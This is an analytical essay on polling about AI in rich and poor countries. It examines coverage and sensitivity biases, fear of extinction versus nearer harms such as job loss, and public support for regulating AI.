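Optimism in these regions depends to a fair extent on who is surveyed. Online polls probably make people in poorer countries look keener on AI than they are, because respondents tend to be better educated and have better internet access than the rest of the population. Interviewers who go to people's homes find far more mixed feelings, and many people with no opinion. But they also find less worry than in the United States, so unrepresentative samples can't explain the whole difference between richer and poorer countries.

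### Who an online panel leaves out

Ipsos (2026) surveyed people online for Google in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, as well as in richer countries. Outside the United States, Ipsos used online panels and river sampling, in which people are invited through adverts or links while they browse other websites. In the United States it used its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits from randomly drawn home addresses. So when Google compares Americans with Mexicans or Nigerians, it is comparing a random sample with volunteers.

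Online polls can miss most people in a poor country, though they miss few in Canada. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports that 22% of people in low-income countries and 41% in lower-middle-income countries had used the internet in the previous 30 days. The share was 31% in Southern Asia and 29% in Eastern Africa. More people have gone online since, but hundreds of millions still have not.

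Missing these people matters only if they think differently from people who are online. The resulting error is called coverage bias. Take an invented country where 40% of adults are online, and 70% of them expect AI to bring benefits. Among the other 60% of adults, only 35% expect benefits. The national figure is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%.

A perfect online poll would report 70%, and interviewing ten times as many people online would not help. In general, the error is

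(1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*),

where *p* is the share of adults online, *a* is the share of them who expect benefits, and *b* is the share of offline adults who do. Here that is 0.6 × 35, or 21 percentage points, enough to turn an evenly divided country into an enthusiastic one.

Weighting an online panel can't add people who don't use the internet. In Southern Asia in 2021, internet use was 23 percentage points lower among women than among men, and only 10% of women with no more than primary education had been online in the past month. If a pollster gives the women in the panel extra weight, a graduate in Mumbai ends up representing a farm worker who has never used the internet.

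In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help people in their country, compared with 28% of those without it. Some of that 16-point gap reflects differences between countries, since East Asians were unusually hopeful and unusually likely to be online. Even if the full gap applied in Eastern Africa, where 71% of people had not been online recently, a poll of internet users alone would have overstated optimism by about 11 points. That error could make a minority view look like a majority view, but it is too small to make a country where most people fear AI look enthusiastic.

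Volunteers can also differ from other internet users, as two surveys in South Africa suggest. Google's survey found that 70% of South African adults had used an AI chatbot, iAfrica reported. A few months earlier, Poushter and colleagues had found through face-to-face interviews that only 61% of South African adults had heard or read anything about AI, and 34% had heard nothing. For both surveys to be right, awareness would have had to rise by at least nine points within months, even if everyone who had heard of AI had used a chatbot. It is much more likely that Google's South African sample consisted largely of people at ease with technology.

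In the same survey, Google reports that 40% of Americans had used a chatbot. Taken at face value, this means South Africans were nearly twice as likely as Americans to have tried one. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans were using AI in early 2026. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) gives the report's averages for generative AI use as 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones. Having ever used a chatbot is a lower bar than using AI in a given quarter, but Google's survey applied that lower bar to Americans as well as South Africans.

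Google reported that 69% of Indians were more excited than concerned, while 16% told Pew they were mainly excited. Even among Indians who gave Pew an answer, about nine in ten of those with mixed feelings would have to count as excited to match Google's figure. Google's more positive question may have moved some of them, but its sample also left out Indians who are offline, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

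### The World Risk Poll, before ChatGPT

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, pays Gallup to run the World Risk Poll, which reaches people whether or not they use the internet. Gallup described AI to respondents as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

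The 2019 poll covered 154,195 people in 142 countries. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) reports that at least 40% of people in both North America and Latin America expected harm from AI, compared with 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. The institute's summary was that the West is more worried than the East. That summary leaves out Africa, where the next poll found the most pessimism.

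In 2021 Gallup put the question to 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two columns, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither, no opinion or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | 33% |
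| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 27% |

In all four African regions, more people expected AI to harm than to help. Majorities expected harm in Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%). More people also expected harm than help in Southern Asia and Latin America, but by smaller margins. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* suggests that people in some countries may see AI as reinforcing existing discrimination. That would be consistent with the criticism that safety work ignores harms in Africa, but the pollsters did not ask people for their reasons.

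Most recent surveys find that people in poor countries are less worried about AI than Europeans, but this table suggests the reverse. For example, in 2021, 57% of Kenyans and 20% of Germans expected AI mostly to harm people in their country, but in Pew's 2025 survey, the two publics had almost the same levels of concern and excitement.

Neither survey relied on an online panel in Kenya, so the exclusion of people who are offline can't explain the change. Much of it may come from the difference in questions, since Pew asked about AI in daily life, which is less alarming to picture than a robot that makes its own decisions. Opinion may also have changed. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many Kenyans may have come to associate AI with a useful chatbot rather than a robot, while Germans may have become warier as AI reached their workplaces. The surveys don't show how much of the change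 each explanation accounts for.

The 51% in Eastern Africa therefore describes opinion in 2021, and an advocate should not quote it as current African opinion. It is still evidence against the idea that people in poorer countries are hopeful about technology by temperament. If Arora is right that young people in those countries expect AI to improve their lives because earlier technology did, that expectation was not yet widespread in Eastern Africa at the time.

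The poll also raises doubts about optimism in Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Ipsos' annual survey among others, describes countries there as "consistently the most optimistic". But Roupakia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*, notes that 36% of the region's men and 30% of its women expected AI mostly to benefit people, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide. Roupakia calls this outlook "cautious or uncertain". "Uncertain" seems more accurate, because the share expecting harm was also slightly below the world average.

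Newer interviews in Southeast Asia give little support to the claim that its people are the world's most optimistic about AI. In Indonesia, the only Southeast Asian country in Pew's 2025 survey, 32% of adults were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited. Bautista and colleagues found more concern in the Philippines than anywhere else they looked. The claim is much safer if limited to people who answer online polls.

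An online panel can also misrepresent how religious a population is. In 2021, 32% of people who said religion was important in their daily lives expected AI to help, and 34% expected it to harm. Among everyone else, 48% expected help and 21% harm. Education and internet access did not explain the gap. Among internet users with post-secondary education, 47% of the religious group expected help, compared with 64% of the others. A panel could therefore match a country's age, sex and education, and still overstate its optimism by recruiting too few religious people.

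### Face-to-face and phone surveys since 2024

Pew's 2025 interviews in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India are the best test of whether the optimism persists when offline people are included. In all four countries, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, by 14 points in Kenya, 12 in South Africa, 4 in Nigeria and 3 in India. In South Africa, 30% were mainly concerned, 42% had mixed feelings and 18% were mainly excited.

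The critics can't cite those results as evidence that hope exceeds fear. But the gap in the United States was 40 points, so advocates can't claim that Indians or Nigerians are nearly as worried as Americans. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were also more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce employment.

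Pew's data also indicate that online polls probably still overstate optimism. In the chapter on concern and excitement, Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education and less frequent internet users were particularly likely to be mainly concerned, while people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited. The pattern from the World Risk Poll therefore still held after chatbots arrived, at least across Pew's countries as a whole.

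Other pollsters have surveyed poorer countries without online panels. For the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, the polling firm GeoPoll phoned about 1,000 people in each of 19 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Those countries included Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nigeria, Egypt and the Comoros, which international AI polls seldom cover. In Germany and the United States, the survey used online panels recruited at random.

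Phone surveys reach people who have a basic handset and no internet, but they miss people without a phone, who are likely to be poorer and more rural. GeoPoll dialled random numbers only in some countries, and it set quotas for age, gender and education. An education quota ensures that enough people with little schooling take part, but those who do may not be typical of others with little schooling. GeoPoll's samples are still probably more representative of the population than an online panel in the same countries would be.

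Gallup's 2026 World Poll is the strongest evidence for the critics. It is not an online panel survey, and positive feelings about AI still led in nearly all the countries Chalfant reported on. That result would be very hard to explain if the only optimists were internet users who volunteer for surveys. However, the poll's questions about feelings leave out people who have not heard of AI, and an online panel would also miss some of them.

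The regional surveys with the best coverage of Africa and Latin America have asked fairly little about AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries to Latinobarómetro, a long-running survey of Latin American opinion. Across four rounds between 2017 and 2023, 63% agreed that AI or robots threatened jobs, including 17.5% who strongly agreed. Fear was higher among people on the political left and among people with less education, the group an online panel is most likely to lack.

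The trend in those data is much less reliable than the total, because the question kept changing:

| Year | What Latinobarómetro asked about |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Whether AI and robots would remove more jobs than they created |
| 2018 | Whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's |
| 2020 | Whether robots would take away the respondent's workplace within 10 years |
| 2023 | Whether robots would take the respondent's job in 10 years' time |

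Agreement peaked at about 84% in 2018, when the question also covered threats to relatives' jobs, so people who were retired or secure in their own jobs could agree if they thought a relative was at risk. Nobody strongly disagreed that year, which is implausible among thousands of respondents and suggests that the answer options or their coding also differed. Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge the change of wording but treat the questions as equivalent in their models. The apparent fall in agreement by 2020 may largely reflect these changes rather than Latin Americans feeling safer.

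The analysis also leaves out anyone who did not answer every question it uses. People who can't answer questions about robots, the economy or their own political position are probably less educated on average, so even this study may understate fear a little. The link with education is the more reliable result, because a change in wording between rounds would not create it within a single round.

Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public attitudes across Africa, has focused on the internet rather than AI. *Connected and Concerned*, by Asunka and English, found that 52% of internet users in seven countries surveyed in late 2024 were concerned about the security of their personal information online. Only about a third of respondents considered themselves familiar with the tools and skills for protecting it. *Africans are increasingly online* (Afrobarometer, 2026) found that 84% of adults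 with internet access go online at least a few times a week. These findings support Orembo's point that Africans face digital risks now, but they don't show what Africans think about AI or about losing control of it.

### People who have heard little about AI

Including offline people in surveys creates a new problem, because many of them know almost nothing about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47% of Americans. About a third of adults in Nigeria (32%), South Africa (34%) and India (35%), and about half in Kenya, had heard nothing about it. Another 19% of Indians did not answer the question.

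People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between income per person and the share who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, so income can account for roughly two thirds of the differences between countries in awareness. If a survey finds less worry in a poor country such as Kenya than in a rich one such as Canada, the difference may reflect how far news about AI has spread as much as how people judge it.

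The reported level of optimism can also depend on how missing answers are treated. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 32% of people without internet access expected AI to do harm, 28% expected it to help, and 38% had no opinion or did not know. Counting only those who took a side raises the share expecting help from 28% to 47%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is based on fewer than two thirds of offline respondents.

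Pollsters can report a range to show how much non-response could affect a result. In Pew's survey of India, the share who were mainly concerned about AI would rise from 19% to about 45% if everyone who gave no answer were also mainly concerned. That is unlikely, because most of these people probably have no view, but the 19% still does not prove that four in five Indians are relaxed about AI.

Gallup's awareness question has a similar effect. If half of a country's adults had heard of AI and 60% of those felt something positive about it, a headline could say that most people who know about AI have positive feelings, even though people with positive feelings would make up only 30% of all adults. The effect is much smaller in a typical country, where most adults have heard of AI, but it could be large in the poorest of the countries Gallup has yet to report on.

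Surveying people who have heard of AI but never used it is defensible. Lau and Nugroho report that many of them gave thoughtful answers when Gallup tested its questions. One Indian non-user explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

Those interviews are too few to show how well non-users understand AI in general, and Gallup says it will monitor their comprehension during the full poll before drawing firm conclusions. If the poll confirms that non-users understand enough to answer, it would make more sense to divide people by whether they have heard of AI than by whether they use it. Excluding non-users would be a serious mistake in any case, because Microsoft's figures imply that about 85% of working-age people in developing countries do not use generative AI.

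### Optimism in China

Whether a survey includes China can change its worldwide result. In 2021, 39% of people worldwide expected AI to mostly help and 28% expected it to mostly harm, compared with 56% and 13% in China.

The same report also includes figures that exclude China. Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so the foundation's analysis of that subject leaves out all three countries. Among everyone else, between 33% and 35% expected help and between 32% and 35% expected harm, so the optimists' lead almost disappeared. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have too few people to affect the result much, so nearly all of the difference came from China.

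In 2019 only 9% of Chinese respondents expected harm from AI, but some may not have said what they thought. Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, which shows that the authorities limit what pollsters may ask. The question about AI is less sensitive, but the Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, so respondents may feel that they are criticising official policy if they tell a stranger that AI will mostly harm the country.

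Still, there are good reasons to think that much of the optimism was real. In 2021, 70% of South Koreans and 62% of Japanese expected AI mostly to help, higher shares than in China, and people in those democracies can criticise government policy freely. The 28% of Chinese respondents who gave no opinion were not unusual, since the share was the same in Sweden. Even if all of them privately expected harm, the total expecting harm would be 41%, well below the 56% who expected help. If those who gave no opinion are left out, a tie would require more than a third of the people who said "help" to have been hiding the opposite view.

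The comparison with neighbours is weaker today. South Koreans and Japanese gave mostly mixed answers to Pew in 2025, while 69% of people in China told KPMG that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The questions differ, so this doesn't show that Chinese opinion has diverged from theirs, but their earlier enthusiasm is no longer good evidence that China's is real. Pew and Google both left China out of their 2025 surveys. UNDP interviewed 1,008 people there by phone, which avoids relying on an online panel, but respondents may still have worried that someone was listening.

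Researchers can test for this kind of caution with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will mostly harm people in this country". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their view on any one of them. If the averages in an invented survey were 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people would agree with the sensitive statement. If only 13% said so when asked directly, more than half of the pessimists could be hiding their view because they are afraid to speak openly. Until someone runs such a test on AI in China, the direct answers are the best evidence available, and they count against any advocate's claim that humanity as a whole is worried.

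## Whether people fear extinction or nearer harms

People who describe their worries about AI in their own words mostly mention jobs, misinformation and a lack of rules. Many more express concern about extinction or loss of control when pollsters ask about it directly. That share ranges from under 10% to about 60%, depending on the question. Few people think AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, and few voters count it among their top issues. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

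### Why one fear produces such different percentages

Two American polls from April 2023 seem to contradict each other. YouGov found that 46% of adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults the same month and estimated that only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction.

British results vary in the same way. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI or robots. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI.

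| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | They were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | AI was at least somewhat likely to end it, with no date given | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | AI was one of up to three likeliest causes, chosen from a list | 17% |
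| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | AI was one of the three likeliest causes, in their own words | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | AI was the single likeliest cause, chosen from a list | 4% |

All of these can be true at once. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% from nuclear war, 4% from climate change, 3% from a pandemic and 2% from AI may well be concerned about AI, but would choose nuclear war as the most likely cause and leave AI out of the top three. If the two American samples represent the same public, at least 42% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity but did not think AI was the most likely cause.

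YouGov's other results fit this explanation. It asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI ranked fifth in level of concern. Two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share were concerned about world war. Just over half were concerned about a pandemic, and about as many were concerned about climate change.

Answers also depend on the time period in the question. YouGov didn't specify one, so respondents could have been thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. In Rethink Priorities' poll, extending the period from 10 years to 50 more than doubled the share who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely.

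Earlier questions in the survey probably didn't inflate the 46%. YouGov first asked 20,810 adults the question just after telling them about a letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints on social media, it ran a second poll without that introduction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and concern was again 46%.

Naming a cause did increase concern. Before the second poll mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than the general outcome that includes it. Part of the concern about AI may therefore come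 from hearing the pollster describe the danger.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. It can mean that someone thinks an outcome is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings by asking Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. In another of its American surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. A 15% chance that everyone dies would normally be considered an emergency, so either many people don't mean such numbers literally, or they can believe in a huge risk without feeling much about it.

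General worry about AI is a poor measure of worry about extinction, because different people hold the two worries. Pew found that older people were more likely than the young to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life in 18 of 25 countries. But in YouGov's 2023 poll of Americans, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. So were 63% of people who often used AI tools and 37% of those who never did. Young Americans were more concerned about extinction in general, which explains some of the age gap, but they were no more concerned than older Americans about nuclear weapons.

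### What comes to mind without a prompt

In the 2024 British survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 58% of people would name climate change as a likely cause of extinction, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. A quarter would name asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events, nearly three times as many as would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked a similar question earlier and reported that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

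Putting AI on a list nearly doubled its share in Britain, from 9% to 17%, but climate change's share fell from 58% to 38%. AI's higher figure is more striking because YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes on average, while most of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three, which would lower the typical share in YouGov's poll.

Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may fear looking silly if they bring it up. Its 2023 American poll included a rough test for embarrassment. It asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the assumption that people who hide their own views will still report other people's honestly. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. Some respondents may have hidden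 their views, or they may equally have overestimated how worried others were. Even if embarrassment explained the whole difference, fewer than one in five would have held the view.

Lack of awareness may matter more, since people are unlikely to name a danger from a project they have never heard of. In Public First's *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues found that 40% of British adults had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, and 21% thought trying was a good idea.

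In 2016, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden rise in 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known and AI leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The rise doesn't seem to have continued over the next two years. In YouGov's later survey of nine Western countries, including Britain, 9% to 16% of people in each country chose AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI, according to YouGov's tables. All of these polls were taken before the warnings of September 2026.

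Even at the end of 2023, more Britons associated AI with everyday effects than with extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 50% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, while 18% thought first of humanity's survival. YouGov published the figures during an international AI safety summit in Britain, when the extinction warnings were again in the news.

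### American polls in 2026

The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and listed AI, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% listed AI. Rounding could move either figure by a few points, but roughly nine in ten voters who expected extinction still put two other issues ahead of AI. Expecting extinction had little to do with whether voters treated AI as a political priority.

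The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care but rank AI third. Some voters may also expect extinction to come long after their lifetimes. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Some evidence supports this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain's team considers the most exposed to AI.

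The team also expects opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. Opinion could well shift the same way over job losses. The comparison is less helpful for extinction, because voters can't respond to it afterwards. Advocates would have to rely on a smaller disaster to make the danger feel real.

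For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers in March and April instead of choosing from a list. When asked how they felt about AI, they most commonly worried about a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few people said that even the builders of AI didn't seem to feel in control of it.

This supports the critics who say that nearer harms come first, although people worried about "lack of regulation" could be thinking of either a fake video or a system that nobody can shut down. Existential risk came up in a later question, but only because the pollster quoted Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether people trusted Musk to manage it.

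In the same poll, 48% of respondents expressed fear of AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it, but they had just heard an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Comparing that 48% with the worries people raised unprompted would exaggerate the fear of job loss, just as comparing YouGov's 46% with them would exaggerate the fear of extinction.

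British answers to an open question are similarly hard to classify. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Trust, control and misuse were prominent worries, but "control" might mean control over personal data or over a superintelligence. YouGov notes that the sample was not representative, because people had volunteered to talk to an AI.

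Nearer harms can also seem distant to the people who name them. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of workers were worried about their own current job. Dupont and colleagues found a similar gap in Britain, where 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment and about 24% expected their own job to disappear entirely. Many people who worry about AI and jobs are apparently worried about other people's jobs.

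### Loss of control in Public First's 15 countries

Public First's survey is the broadest recent source on loss of control over AI. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that slightly more than one in three people counted AI development among their main worries for the next five years. AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers.

Public First's figure of a third is far higher than the 6% in The Argument's poll, but the polls asked different questions. Public First asked about concerns over the next five years, while The Argument asked voters for their two top issues. AI can be a common concern about the future and still rarely decide a vote. "AI development" also covers everything from deepfakes to extinction, so the result alone doesn't show that people rank the advocates' main fears highly.

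The survey's results on specific fears are more useful to advocates. Job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common concerns, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the 15 countries surveyed were emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), so the results are some evidence that fear of losing control isn't confined to Western campaigners.

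*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss topped the list of fears among Americans. If loss of control was more prominent across the 15 countries than in the United States, people elsewhere may think about it more than Americans do, which would be evidence against calling it an American obsession. But the two articles rank these fears without giving percentages, so the differences may be tiny. They also don't break down the fear of AI taking control by country, so the people who described it could have been mostly Canadians and Germans or mostly Nigerians and Indians.

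American opinion of AI has worsened in Public First's surveys. In 2025, 40% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 36% thought it would make society worse. A year later, 31% thought better and 40% thought worse. Dahlkamp reports growing worry about AI's use of resources, its threat to jobs and its potential to spread misinformation. These are nearer harms, so advocates would need other evidence to show that fear of extinction is growing.

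Loss of control and extinction are also separate fears. People may imagine machines making irreversible decisions but still expect humanity to survive. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, groups similar questions and averages the level of agreement in each group. As of August 2025, the average was about 62% for concern about superintelligence and loss of control, and 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe. The averages mix different wordings and dates, so the 13-point gap is only a rough guide. The gap fits the AP-NORC Center's finding that about eight in ten Americans want the government to treat human control of AI as an important priority. Advocates can claim more public support when they talk about keeping control of AI than when they talk about extinction.

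### How few countries have answered a question about extinction

The Ready Research database had 1,785 questions from 50 countries. Its largest group on extinction or catastrophic risk had 13 questions from ten countries. Two narrower groups, one on concern about extinction and one on how people perceive the risk, had eight questions in total and covered one and two countries respectively. Together, the three groups covered at most 13 of the 50 countries.

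Pollsters have asked about nearer harms much more widely. The database had 35 questions from 24 countries about losing one's own job to AI. Newer surveys have extended the lead:

| Subject | Source | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or catastrophic risk | Ready Research, largest group | 10 |
| Loss of one's own job | Ready Research | 24 |
| AI taking over many human jobs | Bautista and colleagues | 29 |
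| AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality | Lippert | 37 |

The count of ten may be too low. Fewer than half of the questions in the database belong to a group, and each group covers at least two points in time, so a question that a pollster asked only once might not appear in a group. The count shows where pollsters have repeatedly asked about extinction, but they may also have asked about it in Kenya or Japan.

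Still, the imbalance limits what people can conclude about the Global South. Bautista and colleagues found that roughly six in ten adults across 29 countries worried that AI would take over many jobs, and Lippert found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries. These large samples cover nearer harms. Without equally broad surveys on extinction, a critic can't tell whether people in most poorer countries worry less about it or have been asked about it less often.

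When pollsters ask directly about both extinction and nearer harms, worry about extinction doesn't seem unusual. Average agreement in the database was about 49% both for questions about extinction and for questions about losing one's own job, though the two sets of questions covered different countries. A better comparison would let people name their own worries first, then ask the same people about both risks on the same scale.

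### Whether the two kinds of worry compete

If people had a fixed amount of worry, those who feared one catastrophe would have less to spare for others. YouGov's 2023 results suggest otherwise. Its nine possible causes of extinction worried between 25% and 66% of Americans. If these worries were unrelated, the share of people with all nine would be

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.53 × 0.52 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.37 × 0.31 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0007,

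or fewer than one in a thousand. YouGov found one in ten. At the other extreme, 17% had none of the nine worries, when the same method predicts about 0.3%. Some respondents probably gave the same answer to every item without much thought, and nuclear war and world war are nearly the same fear. But if worries competed, people with all nine should be even rarer than chance predicts, and they were more than a hundred times as common.

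Near and distant worries about AI also tend to go together. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, people who rated extinction within 50 years as more likely also worried more about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Daily worry was more strongly linked to a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell more on job loss because they feel they could do something about it.

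A correlation can't rule out that a campaign about extinction would draw attention away from other harms. Experiments are better evidence, and in Hoes and Gilardi's, reading headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. The critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public therefore has little support, at least over the few minutes an online experiment lasts.

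When a survey limits how many risks people can choose, some may leave out a risk that worries them. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. This gap may reflect the limit rather than greater fear of AI among Republicans, since 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suggests a similar explanation for its British survey, in which voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI. Letting people rate every risk separately would avoid this problem.

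*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should lead with nearer harms. It says extinction is a poor way to mobilise people because they avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The paper also notes that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the famous warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

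Its main evidence is a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The 1,063 American respondents each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the averages.

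The test ranks messages against one another, so the low score for existential risk means that other messages were more persuasive, but the messages about existential risk may still have persuaded people. The test also doesn't measure whether reading about jobs makes people care less about extinction. Each theme had only three messages, so a single weak one can pull down the theme's score. One message about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about average. The paper finds that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, but different messages about extinction might still have done better.

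In polls the paper cites, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Concern about nearer harms was about as common in the paper's own survey of five Western countries, where 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. The difference seems to be in which concerns people would act on. Even with employment, which people in focus groups cared about a lot, they often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than as a reason for political action.

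The paper predicts that campaigns about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, but its message test did not check this. A parent who signs a petition about children's chatbots may be satisfied with age limits and have no interest in superintelligence. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a message on jobs, children or extinction, then offer everyone two petitions, one on chatbots and one on superintelligence. If the messages about jobs and children increased signatures on both petitions, advocates would have good reason to lead with nearer harms.

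## Whether people support regulation, slowdowns and bans

Most people in nearly every country surveyed want AI to be regulated. In the nine rich countries where the British government asked about independent safety tests, majorities support them, and international rules are popular almost everywhere. In Western countries, most people accept that regulation may slow AI down. There are no comparable figures across countries on a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and no nationally representative survey outside the West seems to have asked about either.

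### Regulation and safety testing

The largest study of support for regulation surveyed people online in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, with majorities in almost every country. Only 43% thought their country's existing laws were enough. The University of Melbourne ran the study with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole.

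The percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 13% of people thought both that AI needs regulation and that their country already has enough. People in emerging economies were more likely than others to think existing safeguards were adequate. A Nigerian who agrees that AI needs regulation may therefore want less change than a Canadian who gives the same answer.

Respondents also approved of nearly every kind of regulation they were asked about. They usually preferred national laws, or rules that government and industry draw up together, to self-regulation by companies. But a majority in almost every country also endorsed self-regulation, so both safety advocates and industry lobbyists could cite the study to support their positions.

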